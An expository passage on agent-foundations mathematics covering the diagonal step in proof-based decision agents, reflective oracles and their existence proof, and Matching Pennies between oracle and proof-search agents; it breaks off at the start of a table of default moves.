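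Making the agent slightly uncertain about its own behaviour doesn't help much either. *Embedded Agency* imagines an agent that almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. When it considers going right, it also expects the other effects of the damage, so it may keep going left for no good reason.

### Taking any action that the theory rules out

Vladimir Nesov's solution was to build an unstable loop into the agent. He summarised the rule as "immediately perform any action that implies absurdity". Slepnev's agent, which has a halting oracle to tell it what is provable, follows three steps:

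1. If the theory proves that the agent does not take some action, take that action at once.
2. Otherwise, find a provable payoff for each action, and give up if some action has none.
3. Take the action with the highest payoff.

Step 1 is the diagonal step, also known as "playing chicken with the universe". It applies ContrarianBot's method to every available action. If the theory proved that the agent would not take some action, the agent would take an action that the theory had ruled out. A sound theory therefore contains no such proof, and the step never takes effect. If at least two actions are available, the theory also cannot prove which one the agent will take, because that would rule out the others.

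With the diagonal step, the agent takes the $10. It is easy to prove from the universe's code that taking the $10 pays 10. If the theory also proved that taking the $10 pays 0, the two results would together prove that the agent does not take the $10. But no such proof exists, so the only provable payoffs are the true ones. A proof of P, which would make P true without the diagonal step, would now lead to a false theorem about the agent's action.

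Slepnev applies the same argument to Newcomb's problem. One box contains $1,000, and a predictor puts $1,000,000 in a second box only if it predicts that the agent will take the second box alone. Taking only the second box provably yields $1,000,000 and taking both provably yields $1,000, so the agent takes only the second.

Slepnev originally wrote that the theory would be inconsistent if the diagonal step came into effect, but changed this to "unsound" after a reader's correction. An example is Peano arithmetic with the added false axiom that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. This theory proves that everything is provable, including that the agent does not take the first action it checks. It therefore proves that the diagonal step makes the agent take the first action, and hence that the agent does not take the second. The real agent finds no proof that rules out the first action but does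 find one that rules out the second, so it takes the second. The theory has therefore proved a false statement about the agent, even though it is consistent.

In *UDT with Known Search Order*, Benson-Tilsen (2014) asks whether an agent needs the diagonal step. His agents also have a halting oracle. For each action, they try the possible payoffs in a fixed order and record the first one that is provable. If the theory rules out an action, every payoff for it is provable, so the agent records whichever it tries first. An agent that tries 0 first for the $10 bill and 5 first for the $5 bill will take the $5.

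Benson-Tilsen proves that only one search strategy guarantees the best outcome when the agent knows just the possible actions and payoffs in advance. For every action, that strategy starts with a value at least as high as any possible payoff. This has the same effect as the diagonal step, because if the theory ruled out an action, that action would look as good as possible, so the agent would have a reason to take it.

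### What the diagonal step does not prevent

The diagonal step protects only an agent's reasoning about its own actions. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) studies a procedure that doesn't need a separate diagonal step when it reasons about itself, because it tries outcomes from best to worst. The paper then applies the procedure to finding the best action for a different program, one that always chooses Low. High would yield 3, Med 2 and Low 1. Peano arithmetic proves that the program never chooses Med, so it also proves that if the program chooses Med, the payoff is 3. If the procedure checks Med before High, it returns Med as the best action.

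Even for its own actions, the agent can prove a payoff that it would not actually get. Suppose the $10 bill becomes worthless if the theory proves that the agent will not take it. The theory does not prove this, so the bill is worth $10, but the agent takes the $5. The table compares this bill with an ordinary one, for an agent that checks the $10 first in the diagonal step.

| Rank | Ordinary $10 bill | Trick $10 bill |
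|---|---|---|
| 0 | takes the $10, gets 10 | takes the $10, gets 0 |
| 1 | takes the $5, gets 5 | takes the $5, gets 5 |
| 2 and higher | takes the $10, gets 10 | takes the $5, gets 5 |

The diagonal step applies at ranks 0 and 1, so the agent takes each action once. From rank 2 upwards, it compares the payoffs from those first two ranks. This works with an ordinary bill. But the agent takes the trick bill only at rank 0, where every boxed sentence is true, so the bill is worthless. The theory proves that taking the $10 pays 0, and the agent acts on that proof.

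Small differences between agents can also prevent cooperation. Slepnev notes that the argument for Newcomb's problem also applies to the Prisoner's Dilemma between identical agents, which cooperate. Suppose instead that agent A checks "defect" first in its diagonal step and agent B checks "cooperate" first. At rank 0, A defects and B cooperates, and at rank 1 they swap. At rank 2, each can therefore prove that defecting yields 3 and cooperating yields 0, so both defect and get 1. From rank 3 upwards, no single payoff for defecting holds at every lower rank, so neither agent can prove what defecting yields, and both give up.

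More generally, Benson-Tilsen worries that the agent seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge, and that it is unclear whether the agent would keep the diagonal step if it could edit its own code. The step is also hard to adapt to agents that reason with probabilities. The obvious equivalent is to take any action that has probability 0, but in one framework for assigning probabilities to logical sentences, this rule may give those actions only an infinitesimal probability.

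## A machine that asks an oracle about itself and does the opposite

A proof search can fail, and ContrarianBot's output depends on that failure. A reflective oracle must answer every question with 0 or 1, even one about a machine that consults the oracle. Let M be a machine that asks the oracle whether M outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2. If the oracle answers 1 (yes), M outputs 0. If it answers 0 (no), M outputs 1. M is another version of the liar. Fallenstein and colleagues, who defined reflective oracles in their 2015 paper, write M's output as 1 − O(M, 1/2), where O(M, 1/2) is the oracle's answer. An oracle can answer M's question consistently, but only by tossing a fair coin.

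### What makes an oracle reflective

M is a probabilistic oracle machine, which is a Turing machine with two extra instructions. One flips a coin that comes up heads with any rational probability the program specifies. The other sends a question to the oracle and receives a 0 or a 1. M can include its own code in the question by quining.

A query is a pair (M, p), where M is a machine and p is a rational number from 0 to 1. It stands for the question "does M output 1 with probability greater than p?" For now, M must halt with probability 1 and output 0 or 1, since machines that may run forever need a further rule. An oracle is reflective if it meets two conditions for every query:

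- If M outputs 1 with probability greater than p, the oracle always answers 1.
- If M outputs 1 with probability less than p, the oracle always answers 0.

In both conditions, M runs with access to the same oracle. Neither condition applies when M outputs 1 with probability exactly p, so the oracle can then answer 1, answer 0, or randomize between them with any probability. Fallenstein and colleagues therefore take the answer 1 to mean "at least p" and the answer 0 to mean "at most p", since both are true when the probability is exactly p.

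Each call to the oracle uses fresh randomness, so repeated calls with the same query are independent, but each has the same probability of returning 1. These probabilities, one for each query, fully describe the oracle's behaviour.

*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) uses a definition that assigns each machine a value q. The oracle answers 1 for every threshold below q and 0 for every threshold above it. If a machine always halts with a 0 or a 1, q is the probability that it outputs 1, so the definition reduces to the two conditions above.

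### Why the oracle must toss a fair coin

Let x be the probability that the oracle answers 1 to the query (M, 1/2). M reverses the answer, so it outputs 1 with probability 1 − x. There are three possibilities:

1. If 1 − x is greater than 1/2, the oracle must always answer 1. Then x = 1 and M never outputs 1, which contradicts the assumption.
2. If 1 − x is less than 1/2, the oracle must always answer 0. Then x = 0 and M always outputs 1, which is again a contradiction.
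3. If 1 − x equals 1/2, neither condition applies, so x = 1/2 is acceptable.

Only the third case is possible. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) likewise concludes that any valid reflective oracle must answer 1 to this query with probability exactly 1/2. If the oracle answered 1 with probability 0.6, for example, M would output 1 with probability 0.4, and the oracle would then have to answer 0 every time, which contradicts the assumed 0.6.

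M's program contains no coin flips, so all the randomness in its output comes from the oracle. How often the oracle must answer 1 depends on the program. Suppose another machine, D, asks the oracle twice whether D outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2, and outputs 1 only if both answers are 0. If the oracle answers 1 with probability x, then D outputs 1 with probability (1 − x)², because the calls are independent. By the same three-case argument, (1 − x)² must equal 1/2, so x is 1 − 1/√2, or about 0.293. This probability is irrational, even though the only threshold in D's program is 1/2.

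### Other thresholds

Now pick any threshold p, and let M ask whether it outputs 1 with probability greater than p and again do the opposite of the answer. As before, M outputs 1 with probability 1 − x. If this were greater than p, the oracle would always answer 1 and M would never output 1. If it were less than p, the oracle would always answer 0 and M would always output 1. Both cases are contradictory, so 1 − x = p. The oracle therefore answers 1 with probability 1 − p, and M outputs 1 with probability p.

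With p = 0.9, for example, the oracle returns 1 in 10% of calls. M reverses each answer, so it outputs 1 with probability 0.9. This equals p, so the oracle may answer at random.

The last column of the table gives the probability that a second call to the oracle, made by someone else with the same query, returns the same digit as M's output. M outputs 1 with probability p and the second answer is 1 with probability 1 − p. They are both 1 with probability p(1 − p) and both 0 with the same probability, so they match with probability 2p(1 − p).

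| Threshold p | Oracle answers 1 | M outputs 1 | Second call matches M's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | always | never | never |
| 0.1 | 90% | 10% | 18% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 90% | 18% |
| 1 | never | always | never |

At thresholds 0 and 1, the oracle's answer is certain. With p = 0, it always answers 1, so M never outputs 1. This answer is acceptable even though 0 is not greater than 0, because the oracle may give either answer when M's probability of outputting 1 equals the threshold.

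The programmer sets how often M outputs 1 by choosing the threshold p, much as the choice of default determines what ContrarianBot does. The liar's equation, x = 1 − x, has the solution 1/2 if x can be any number from 0 to 1, but M outputs 1 with that probability only when p = 1/2. At other thresholds, M responds to a different fact about itself, which is whether its probability of outputting 1 is above or below p.

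### Are the oracle's answers wrong?

We can use M to test the claim that a predictor facing an unstable loop must be either wrong or uncorrelated with the truth. The claim holds if we treat the oracle's answers as predictions of M's next output. The answer M receives is always wrong, because M outputs the opposite. A second call is independent of the first, so its answer is uncorrelated with M's output and, at p = 1/2, matches it half the time.

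The answer M receives is wrong as a prediction, but anyone who saw it could reverse it and predict M's output perfectly, like the bystander who watches a prediction go into the red and green box. This is why it matters that the oracle tosses a new coin for each query. If it tossed once and repeated the result forever, an outsider could ask it M's own question and reverse the answer to learn what M would do.

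But the query is about a probability, not the next output. M outputs 1 with probability exactly p, so "at least p" and "at most p" are both true and neither answer is false. This defence depends on the definition allowing either answer when the probability equals p. Someone who read the question literally, as "greater than p", would expect the answer 0 in that case. No oracle could meet that stricter standard, because it would always have to answer 0 to M, and M would then always output 1.

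At every other threshold, the oracle answers queries about M correctly and without randomizing. If M uses the threshold 0.9, for example, the query (M, 1/2) always returns 1. Someone who therefore predicts an output of 1 will be right 90% of the time. M can't prevent this, because it responds only to the answer at 0.9. If M uses the threshold 1/2 instead, nobody can predict its output better than chance unless they see the answer M receives.

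Meulemans and colleagues describe how to find a machine's probability to any precision with a binary search. The search starts with the range from 0 to 1, queries the oracle about the midpoint, and keeps the upper half if the answer is 1 or the lower half if it is 0. For the machine with threshold 0.9, the midpoints 1/2, 3/4 and 7/8 each return 1, and 15/16 returns 0, so four queries place its probability between 0.875 and 0.9375. For the machine with threshold 1/2, the first answer is random, but both halves contain 1/2 as an endpoint. All later answers are certain and narrow the range towards 1/2, whichever half was kept.

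The oracle makes the probabilities consistent, but not the individual outputs. In the earlier ring of three programs that each negate the next, no assignment of definite outputs is consistent. Suppose each program instead asks the oracle whether the next one outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2, and reverses the answer. If any program's probability were above or below 1/2, tracing the effect around the ring would give a contradiction, so each program outputs 1 with probability 1/2. Their outputs are independent, so all eight combinations are equally likely.

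### Why a random answer removes the contradiction

A graph in a unit square shows why randomness helps. The horizontal axis is x, the probability that the oracle answers 1, and the vertical axis is the answer that would be correct for that x. When x is below 1 − p, M outputs 1 with probability greater than p, so the correct answer is 1 and the graph runs along the top of the square. At x = 1 − p the graph drops to the bottom, because the correct answer is 0 when x is above 1 − p.

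An oracle is consistent if its actual probability of answering 1 equals the value plotted above it. The points where the two are equal form the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. A continuous curve from the left side of the square to the right side must meet this diagonal, but a curve with a jump can miss it. For any p strictly between 0 and 1, the graph lies above the diagonal before the jump and below it afterwards. Choosing 0 or 1 as the only correct answer at the jump still leaves no consistent oracle, because the diagonal passes between them.

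A reflective oracle may answer 1 with any probability at the jump. On the graph, this adds a vertical line from top to bottom at x = 1 − p. The line crosses the diagonal at height 1 − p, which is the solution found above. If the oracle could give either definite answer but could not randomize, the graph would gain only the two ends of the line and would still miss the diagonal.

Shizuo Kakutani's fixed-point theorem generalises this picture to rules that assign a set of acceptable values to each input. Each set must have no gaps, meaning that any mixture of two acceptable values is also acceptable. The rule's graph must also include its edges.

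### One oracle for every machine

So far, the oracle has had to answer only one query. A reflective oracle must answer every query about every machine, and each machine can ask about any of the others, so changing one answer can affect infinitely many more. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that such an oracle exists by treating the whole set of answers as a single point in an infinite-dimensional space and finding a fixed point there.

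Each point in the space consists of two functions, query and eval. The number query(M, p) is the probability that the oracle answers 1 to the query (M, p), and eval(M) is a proposed value for the probability that M outputs 1. At this stage, the two functions need not agree with each other or with what the machines do. All the values lie between 0 and 1, so the space is an infinite-dimensional cube. It is convex, meaning it contains the line segment between any two of its points. It is also compact, as Kakutani's theorem requires, because it is a product of closed intervals.

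**The update rule.** For each point (query, eval), the proof specifies a set of acceptable replacements (query′, eval′). The new answers must be correct about the old probabilities:

- If eval(M) > p, then query′(M, p) = 1.
- If eval(M) < p, then query′(M, p) = 0.
- If eval(M) = p, then query′(M, p) can be any number from 0 to 1.

The new probabilities come from running each machine for one step. The description of a machine includes the contents of its working tapes, so a machine that has taken one step counts as another machine, with its own value of eval. There are four kinds of step:

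- After an ordinary step that leads to machine N, eval′(M) = eval(N).
- After a coin flip, eval′(M) is the average of eval for the two possible next machines, weighted by the coin's probabilities.
- If M halts, eval′(M) is its output when that is 0 or 1, and any number from 0 to 1 otherwise.
- If M sends a query to the oracle, eval′(M) is the average of eval for the machines that follow the answers 0 and 1. The weights are 1 − q and q, where q is the old value of query for that question.

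A fixed point is a point that is among its own acceptable replacements. The liar with threshold 1/2 outputs 1 after the answer 0 and outputs 0 after the answer 1, so at a fixed point eval(M) = 1 − query(M, 1/2). Together with the rule for query′, this equation forces both eval(M) and query(M, 1/2) to be 1/2.

The fixed point is consistent, but repeating the update doesn't necessarily lead to it. Suppose the liar starts with query = 1 and eval = 0, and the values for the two halting machines are already correct. The pairs (query, eval) then cycle through (1, 0), (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) forever.

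The set of acceptable replacements is never empty, because the rule always permits at least one value for each number. The set is also convex, meaning that any mixture of two acceptable replacements is acceptable. This holds because each number is either fixed or free to vary over the whole interval from 0 to 1, independently of the others.

It matters here that eval′ uses the old answers. *Strategy Nonconvexity Induced by a Choice of Potential Oracles* gives an example in which new behaviour follows directly from the new answers, and convexity fails. A player asks the oracle up to twice about a fair coin, with threshold 1/2. If the first answer is 0, the player makes move 3. If it is 1, the player asks again, then makes move 1 if the second answer is 1 and move 2 if it is 0. An oracle that always answers 1 produces move 1 every time. An oracle that answers 1 half the time produces moves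 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 25%, 25% and 50%.

No oracle produces an equal mixture of these behaviours, which would give moves 1, 2 and 3 probabilities of 62.5%, 12.5% and 25%. To get move 1 with probability 62.5%, the oracle must answer 1 with probability √0.625, or about 0.79. Moves 2 and 3 then have probabilities of about 16.6% and 20.9%. The update rule in the existence proof avoids this difficulty because the choice of query′ does not affect eval′ until the next update.

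Kakutani's theorem also requires the rule to have a **closed graph**. If a sequence of points approaches a limit, and a sequence of acceptable replacements, one for each point, also approaches a limit, then the limit of the replacements must be an acceptable replacement for the limit of the points.

The formulas for eval′ pass this test because they use only addition and multiplication. For query′, suppose eval(M) is greater than p at the limit. Then it is also greater than p at every point late enough in the sequence, so the new answer is 1 at those points and therefore at the limit. The same argument works when eval(M) is less than p. If eval(M) equals p at the limit, any answer is acceptable.

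In a comment on Fallenstein's *Multibit reflective oracles* (2015), Cole Wyeth says he believes that using the closed-graph condition in this form requires a space whose topology comes from a measure of distance. This space meets that requirement because it has only countably many dimensions. Programs and rational thresholds have finite descriptions, so they can be listed.

The proof uses Ky Fan's 1952 generalisation of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem from finite-dimensional to infinite-dimensional spaces. This guarantees a point (`query`, `eval`) that is one of its own acceptable replacements. If the oracle answers each question with the probability given by `query`, its answers are correct about `eval`, but the proof must still show that `eval` describes what the machines do.

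This last step is an induction on running time. For every number of steps T, eval(M) is at least the probability that M outputs 1 within T steps. This clearly holds for T = 0. Since eval(M) is an average of the values for the next machines, the bound for T steps implies the bound for T + 1. Similarly, 1 − eval(M) is at least the probability that M outputs 0 within T steps. If M always halts with a 0 or a 1, these two probabilities approach a total of 1 as T grows, so eval(M) must equal the probability that M outputs 1, and the oracle is reflective.

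The function eval also makes the proof more general. In *Multibit reflective oracles*, Fallenstein explains that an earlier version gave useful answers only about machines that halt with probability 1 no matter how the oracle behaves. Each value of eval depends only on the next step, so the proof works whether or not a machine halts.

The full theorem is slightly stronger. For any set of queries, and any choice of probabilities on all other queries, there is an oracle that has those probabilities and meets the two conditions on the set. The theorem guarantees that a fixed point exists, but not that it is unique, and it gives no method for finding one. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes a reflective oracle as selecting a fixed point of the players' beliefs about one another.

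### Why an oracle cannot reveal exact probabilities

No oracle can return the exact probability of outputting 1 for every machine that can query it. Suppose machine N asks for the probability that N itself outputs 1, then outputs 1 if the answer is less than 1/2 and 0 otherwise. Any answer less than 1/2 is wrong because N then always outputs 1, making the correct answer 1. Any answer of 1/2 or more is wrong because N then never outputs 1, making the correct answer 0.

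Randomness can't make this oracle work, because only one number can be the exact probability. N's program specifies what happens at 1/2, so the oracle can't fill the gap in the graph. With threshold queries, the oracle's answer determines what happens at the jump.

Even a rough estimate leads to a contradiction if it is always the same. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) considers a machine that calculates, to within 1/3, the probability that the oracle answers 1 when asked whether the machine itself outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2. The machine outputs 0 if its estimate is above 1/2, and 1 otherwise. If the estimate is above 1/2, the machine never outputs 1, so the oracle must always answer 0 and the true probability is 0. If the estimate is 1/2 or less, the machine always outputs 1, so the true probability is 1. In both cases the estimate is off by at least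 1/2, which contradicts the assumption that it is accurate to within 1/3. A similar argument shows that no ordinary program can compute a reflective oracle.

Estimates that vary at random don't cause a contradiction. Suppose the machine instead asks the oracle the same question 1,001 times and outputs 0 if most of the answers are 1, and 1 otherwise. If the oracle answers 1 with probability 1/2, the proportion of 1s will usually be within about three percentage points of 1/2 and is equally likely to fall on either side. The machine therefore outputs 1 half the time, consistent with the oracle's answers. A binary search is consistent for the same reason. A machine can estimate its own probability as precisely as it likes, but it can't reliably compare that probability with a threshold exactly equal to it.

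### Where the idea came from

Reflective oracles grew out of a problem in logic. Alfred Tarski showed in the 1930s that a sufficiently expressive formal language cannot define truth for its own sentences, because it could then express the liar sentence. In March 2013, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) released a draft paper by Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász. An excerpt in MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) explains that a language that cannot contain its own truth predicate can still contain a function that assigns probabilities to its own sentences.

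Christiano's reflection principle applies to a function that assigns probabilities to sentences. If the function gives a sentence a probability strictly between a and b, it must assign probability 1 to the claim that the sentence's probability lies between a and b. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* (Yudkowsky, 2013) illustrates the principle with the sentence "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%," which is true if you assign it 29% and false if you assign it 30%.

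Under Christiano's principle, the system assigns the sentence a probability of 30% but is never certain whether that probability is above or below 30%. Yudkowsky describes this as about a 30% chance of being a tiny bit under and a 70% chance of being a tiny bit over. For the liar machine with threshold 0.3, the oracle likewise answers "at most 0.3" with probability 30% and "at least 0.3" with probability 70%. In both cases, questions about nearby thresholds have definite answers.

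A commenter on Yudkowsky's post explains that the system can state that a probability is within 0.00001 of 70%, but not that it is exactly 70%. The commenter considers this a minor limitation, since programmers don't rely on exact comparisons between decimal numbers either. Yudkowsky recalls that Christiano brought the idea to a workshop, where the group spent the week proving that one version after another would fail. A version that seemed to work emerged the day after the workshop was due to end. Its proof also relied on Kakutani's theorem.

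Christiano discussed the oracle version with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson in March 2013 and worked it out with Jessica Taylor that April, after a MIRI workshop. Instead of a yes or no, their oracle returned a number. Given a machine and a whole number n, it returned a rational number, possibly chosen at random, within 1/n of the machine's probability of outputting 1. Allowing approximate, random answers avoids the contradiction that arises with exact probabilities. If N asks for its own probability to within 1/10, the oracle can return 0.45 half the time and 0.55 the other half. N then outputs 1 half the time, and both answers are within 1/10 of 1/2.

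This work remained in Christiano's emails until November 2014, when Fallenstein published *Topological truth predicates*. The post cites Christiano's reflection principle and the random strategies of game theory as inspirations. The post's counterpart to an oracle takes two sentences that cannot both be true. It returns 0 if the first is true, 1 if the second is true, and an arbitrary, possibly random, answer if neither is.

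The sentences can refer to the oracle's own probabilities, but each must remain true under any sufficiently small change in those probabilities. "The probability is greater than p" and "the probability is less than p" are allowed, but "the probability is exactly p" is not, because the slightest change can make it false. The word "topological" in the title comes from this condition, which excludes the exact statements that would bring back the liar paradox.

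In a comment on the post, Christiano described the earlier version and suggested that computer scientists would find it easier to follow. Fallenstein adopted the suggestion but replaced the approximate numbers with questions about a threshold. In January 2015, *Multibit reflective oracles* introduced the functions query and eval. The paper by Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano followed later that year, with the liar machine as its first example.

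## Matching Pennies between two machines that can predict each other

In Matching Pennies, two players each show one side of a coin at the same moment. The matcher wins if the sides are the same, and the mismatcher wins if they differ. The winner gets 1 and the loser gets 0. Wyeth and colleagues note that William Goldman's *The Princess Bride* contains a version of this game. Vizzini has to guess which of two cups Westley has poisoned, so he tries to work out what Westley expects him to think.

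If both players are deterministic and predict each other perfectly, they form an unstable loop. The matcher plays the move it predicts from the mismatcher, and the mismatcher plays the opposite of the move it predicts from the matcher, so the loop has a single negation. If the matcher shows heads, the mismatcher shows tails. The matcher must then switch to tails, so the mismatcher switches to heads, and the matcher must go back to heads.

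Fallenstein and colleagues use this game to challenge decision theory's standard assumption that an ideal reasoner who knows exactly which world she is in can work out the outcome of each of her actions. They give both players unlimited computing power and a complete description of the world, including each other's source code. Each player's move then follows from facts the other knows, but they can't both predict correctly.

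The statement of the problem they quote comes from Binmore's *Modeling Rational Players* (1987). Binmore imagined machines that exchange their code before the game starts. Even a universal Turing machine, which can run any other program, cannot "predict its opponents' behavior perfectly and simultaneously participate in the action of the game". Binmore concluded that perfect rationality is, in this sense, an unattainable ideal.

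Game theorists usually solve Matching Pennies with mixed strategies, in which players choose at random. The only Nash equilibrium is for both players to show heads with probability 1/2. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) explains that an opponent who can predict your move will win, so your move should be unpredictable even to you. The entry adds that theorists disagree about whether a mixed strategy describes a player who actually uses a randomizing device or only the other players' uncertainty about what she will do.

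Fallenstein and colleagues instead object that classical game theory needs an explicit list of players and treats them as special objects, although real players are as much a part of the physical world as rocks or clouds. With a reflective oracle, the players can be ordinary programs inside the world they reason about, and the randomness has a definite source.

### An agent that asks one question

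Suppose an agent has two actions, 0 and 1. A program W takes an action as input, simulates the rest of the world, and returns the outcome. A utility function u gives each outcome a value between 0 and 1. The utility is u(1) when the agent takes action 1 and u(0) when it takes action 0. These values can vary from run to run because W may contain randomness.

Now define a machine E that runs W once with each action and then flips a coin. E outputs 1 with probability

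(u(1) − u(0) + 1)/2

The difference u(1) − u(0) lies between −1 and 1, so adding 1 and halving the result turns it into a probability. The agent's whole program is A = O(E, 1/2), which queries the oracle on whether E outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2 and returns the answer as the agent's action.

Averaged over all the randomness in W, E outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2 exactly when action 1 has the higher expected utility. In that case a reflective oracle must answer 1, so the agent takes action 1. If action 0 has the higher expected utility, the probability is less than 1/2 and the oracle must answer 0. If the two are equal, the oracle may return either answer with any probability, and both actions are equally good. So the agent always maximises expected utility. Conversely, if the agent maximises expected utility, the oracle meets the reflection conditions on this query.

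In one example from the paper, action 0 earns $20 and action 1 earns $15. If we measure utility as a fraction of $20, E outputs 1 with probability (0.75 − 1 + 1)/2, or 0.375. The oracle therefore always answers 0, and the agent takes the $20.

The agent can't run W many times and compare the results, because W may contain another agent that does the same, and then the simulations would never end. Asking a single question about E avoids this. If E ran, it would run W, which would run the other agent, which would ask its own question and stop. But E never needs to run, because it only has to appear in the question.

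An agent could instead use the oracle to estimate both expected utilities and pick the higher one. Wyeth and colleagues explain that this fails when the two actions tie. An agent that kept refining its estimates until one was clearly higher would never finish. Ties are expected in Matching Pennies because both players are exactly indifferent in equilibrium.

The same design handles more than two actions. The agent compares the first two, then compares the better one with the next, and so on. The design can also handle uncertainty about the world, because W can begin by picking a hypothesis at random according to the agent's beliefs.

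### How the oracle makes both players random

Suppose both players are agents of this kind, and action 1 is heads. Let x be the probability that the matcher shows heads, and y the probability that the mismatcher does.

If the matcher shows heads, it wins with probability y, and if it shows tails, it wins with probability 1 − y. If the mismatcher shows heads, it wins with probability 1 − x, and if it shows tails, it wins with probability x. Their machines, E₁ and E₂, therefore have these probabilities:

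- P(E₁ = 1) = (y − (1 − y) + 1)/2 = y
- P(E₂ = 1) = ((1 − x) − x + 1)/2 = 1 − x

The matcher's choice in effect depends on whether the mismatcher shows heads more than half the time, and the mismatcher's choice depends on whether the matcher shows tails more than half the time.

Suppose y is greater than 1/2. Then the oracle's answer must always make the matcher show heads, so x = 1. Then 1 − x = 0, so the mismatcher always shows tails and y = 0, a contradiction. If y is less than 1/2, the same steps give x = 0 and then y = 1, another contradiction. So y = 1/2. The mismatcher can randomize only if 1 − x = 1/2, so x = 1/2.

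Both players therefore show heads with probability 1/2, as in the Nash equilibrium. Their queries are independent, so all four pairs of moves are equally likely and each player wins half the time.

Different payoffs can give probabilities other than 1/2. Suppose the matcher gets 1 for matching on heads but only 1/2 for matching on tails, while the mismatcher's payoffs stay the same. Then P(E₁ = 1) becomes (y − (1 − y)/2 + 1)/2, which equals 1/2 only when y = 1/3. The matcher still shows heads half the time, but the mismatcher now shows heads a third of the time. Changing the matcher's payoffs therefore changes only the mismatcher's behaviour, which is a well-known but counterintuitive property of mixed equilibria.

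This oddity is part of a long-standing puzzle. In equilibrium, the mismatcher expects the same payoff from heads and tails, so it has no reason to choose heads with probability 1/3 rather than any other. The oracle agent asks a question and acts on the answer instead of choosing a probability, and 1/3 is the only probability that keeps the oracle's answers consistent. This explains where the randomness comes from, but the construction assumes that both players share an oracle whose answers are already consistent, so the puzzle is now about the oracle instead of the players.

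An oracle agent randomizes only when its actions have equal expected payoffs. If the matcher plays against a coin that lands heads 51% of the time, then y = 0.51, so the oracle always answers 1. The matcher therefore shows heads every time and wins 51% of the games. It treats the coin as part of W, just as it treats a rival agent.

### From oracles to Nash equilibria and back

Fallenstein and colleagues prove the result for any finite number of players with two actions each. Each player i has its own machine Eᵢ and takes the action O(Eᵢ, 1/2). The players' probabilities form a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle is reflective on all of these queries. This follows from the result for a single agent. The oracle is reflective on a player's query exactly when that player uses only actions that maximise expected utility given what the others do, and the players are in a Nash equilibrium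 exactly when all of them do this.

Every Nash equilibrium of such a game can arise in this way. Given an equilibrium, we can fix the oracle's answers to the players' queries so that they produce its probabilities. By the existence theorem from the previous section, some oracle has these fixed answers and is reflective on every other query. This oracle is also reflective on the players' queries because the fixed answers form an equilibrium. If a game has several equilibria, which one the players reach therefore depends on the oracle.

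Wyeth and colleagues extend the result to computable games with many rounds, in which rewards count for less the later they arrive. Each program has access to every player's code through Kleene's recursion theorem and uses the oracle at every turn to compare its actions. The resulting strategies form a subgame perfect equilibrium, which is a Nash equilibrium in which every player would act optimally even after moves that never occur in actual play.

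There is also a construction in the opposite direction, from games to oracles. Take a finite set of n queries. The machines in these queries must consult the oracle only about queries in the set, and each machine can make at most B calls. Fallenstein and colleagues build a game with n(2B + 1) players whose equilibria give the oracle's answers:

- There are n main players, one for each query (M, p). The probability that a main player chooses 1 is the probability that the oracle answers 1. Choosing 0 pays p, and choosing 1 pays, on average, the probability that M outputs 1.
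- There are nB copy players, B for each main player. A machine that repeats a query receives independent answers, so the game needs several independent samples of the main player's choice.
- There are nB auxiliary players, one for each copy. Their payoffs force each copy to use the same probability as its main player.

A main player's best choices are therefore exactly the answers that a reflective oracle may give.

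A variant of Matching Pennies keeps the copies accurate. The copy gets a payoff of 1 if it makes the same choice as the auxiliary player. The auxiliary player gets a payoff of 1 if it differs from the copy but agrees with the main player. Suppose the main player chooses 1 with probability q and the copy does so with probability r. The auxiliary player's expected payoff is r(1 − q) from choosing 0 and q(1 − r) from choosing 1. The first exceeds the second by r − q, so if r were greater than q, the auxiliary player would always choose 0. The copy would then always choose 0 to match it, so r would be 0 and could not be greater than q. If r were less than q, both would always choose 1, which is also a contradiction, so r must equal q.

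The liar machine with threshold 1/2, which makes one call to the oracle, becomes a three-player game. The main player gets 1/2 for choosing 0. For choosing 1, it gets 1 if the copy chooses 0 and nothing otherwise. If both choose 1 with probability x, then choosing 1 gives an average of 1 − x, and the only equilibrium has x = 1/2. The machine D, which makes two calls, needs five players, and in equilibrium its main player chooses 1 with probability 1 − 1/√2.

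For these limited sets of queries, the construction gives a simpler proof that a suitable oracle exists. The proof uses John Nash's theorem that every finite game has an equilibrium, instead of a fixed-point theorem for infinite-dimensional spaces. Any algorithm that finds Nash equilibria can also find the oracle's answers.

### The same game with proof searches

Now suppose the players search for proofs instead. The matcher shows heads if it finds a proof that the mismatcher shows heads, and otherwise shows tails. The mismatcher shows tails if it finds a proof that the matcher shows heads, and otherwise shows heads. Write a for "the matcher shows heads" and b for "the mismatcher shows heads". The rules are:

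- a ↔ □b
- b ↔ ¬□a

With heads in place of cooperation, these are the rules for FairBot against ContrarianBot. The rank calculation gives the following table.

| Rank | □b | Matcher | □a | Mismatcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | heads | true | tails |
| 1 | false | tails | true | tails |
| 2 | false | tails | false | heads |
| higher | false | tails | false | heads |

The matcher shows tails and the mismatcher shows heads, so the mismatcher wins every time. This pair of moves is not an equilibrium, because the matcher would win if it showed heads.

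A stronger theory would not help the matcher, as long as it proves only true sentences. If the matcher found a proof that the mismatcher shows heads, it would show heads too. The mismatcher would then find a proof of this and show tails, so the matcher would have proved something false, as with ContrarianBot. The matcher therefore finds no such proof and shows tails. If the mismatcher's theory is also sound, it can't prove that the matcher shows heads, so the mismatcher shows heads by default.

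Both machines show their default moves, so the defaults determine the winner. A matcher that defaults to heads searches for a proof that the mismatcher shows tails. A mismatcher that defaults to tails searches for a proof that the matcher shows tails. Both searches fail in all four combinations of defaults.

| Matcher's default | Mismatcher's default | Winner |
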